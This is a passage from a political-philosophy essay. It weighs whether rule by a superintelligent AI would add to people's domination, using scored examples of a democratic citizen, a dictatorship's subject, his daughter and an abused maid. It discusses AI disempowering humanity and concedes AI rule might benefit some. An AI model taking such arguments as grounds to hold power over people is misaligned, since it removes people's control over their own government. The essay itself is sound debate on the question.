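A critic can object that all these calculations compare AI rule with a democracy in which people already control their government. Many people have no such control, including the roughly 1.4 billion in China, who cannot vote the ruling party out. Even people in richer democracies have limited faith in their governments. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that people are significantly less confident that governments can balance competing interests fairly than they are in public administrative services. And an employee whose boss can fire her at will is dominated at work, even if her parliament is a good one.

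The cost rule therefore counts only the domination that AI rule would add to what people already suffer. Suppose domination is scored on the same scale as welfare, and AI rule would put everyone at 40. A citizen of a well-run democracy is already at 5, because no democracy protects her perfectly. AI rule would add 35 for her, which is more than the welfare gain of 30, so she should reject it. A subject of a dictatorship is already at 35, so AI rule would add only 5 for him. If his welfare also rises by 30, he should accept it.

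Disempowerment by AI might even reduce domination for some people. One example is a maid whose employer has taken her passport and whose local police take his side. An AI that ran honest courts could return the passport and punish the employer if he threatened her. She would have this protection only by the AI's permission, but at present she has none. She would exchange several masters who interfere with her every day for a single distant one that never does. Republicans should admit that this could be a gain in freedom for her, since domination comes in degrees. They can add that the AI could interfere with her more easily than her employer can, and in more of her life, so the change would be a gain only if she gave more weight to relief from her present masters than to the AI's greater power over her.

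A human dictatorship also has weaknesses that a superintelligence may lack. Dictators grow old and soldiers desert. Spain held free elections less than two years after General Franco died in November 1975. Suppose the subject of the dictatorship expects democracy in 20 years and has 50 years to live. Under human rule, he suffers a wrong of 35 for 20 years and 5 for the next 30, an average of 17. AI rule would raise this to 40, an increase of 23, which is less than the gain of 30, so he should still prefer it. But his daughter, born just before democracy arrives, would suffer a wrong of only 5 under human rule. For her, as for the citizen of the democracy, AI rule adds 35, which is more than the gain.

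If he accepts AI rule on his daughter's behalf, he gives up a freedom that she would have had. If outsiders install it without asking either of them, they act like the parents in Ypi's second forced marriage, where the husband is better but the woman still did not choose him. Outsiders could instead use AI to help him in ways that leave no one in charge of him, such as getting him past censorship or giving him legal advice. This would probably raise his income less than AI rule would, but his daughter would keep her chance to live without a master.

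The critic's point does not support AI rule over people who already govern themselves. The maid's lack of protection is a reason to protect her, and people who have escaped her position have no reason to return to it just because others are still there. But it does mean that a republican who campaigns against AI rule in the name of freedom while offering the maid nothing is asking her to keep her current masters.
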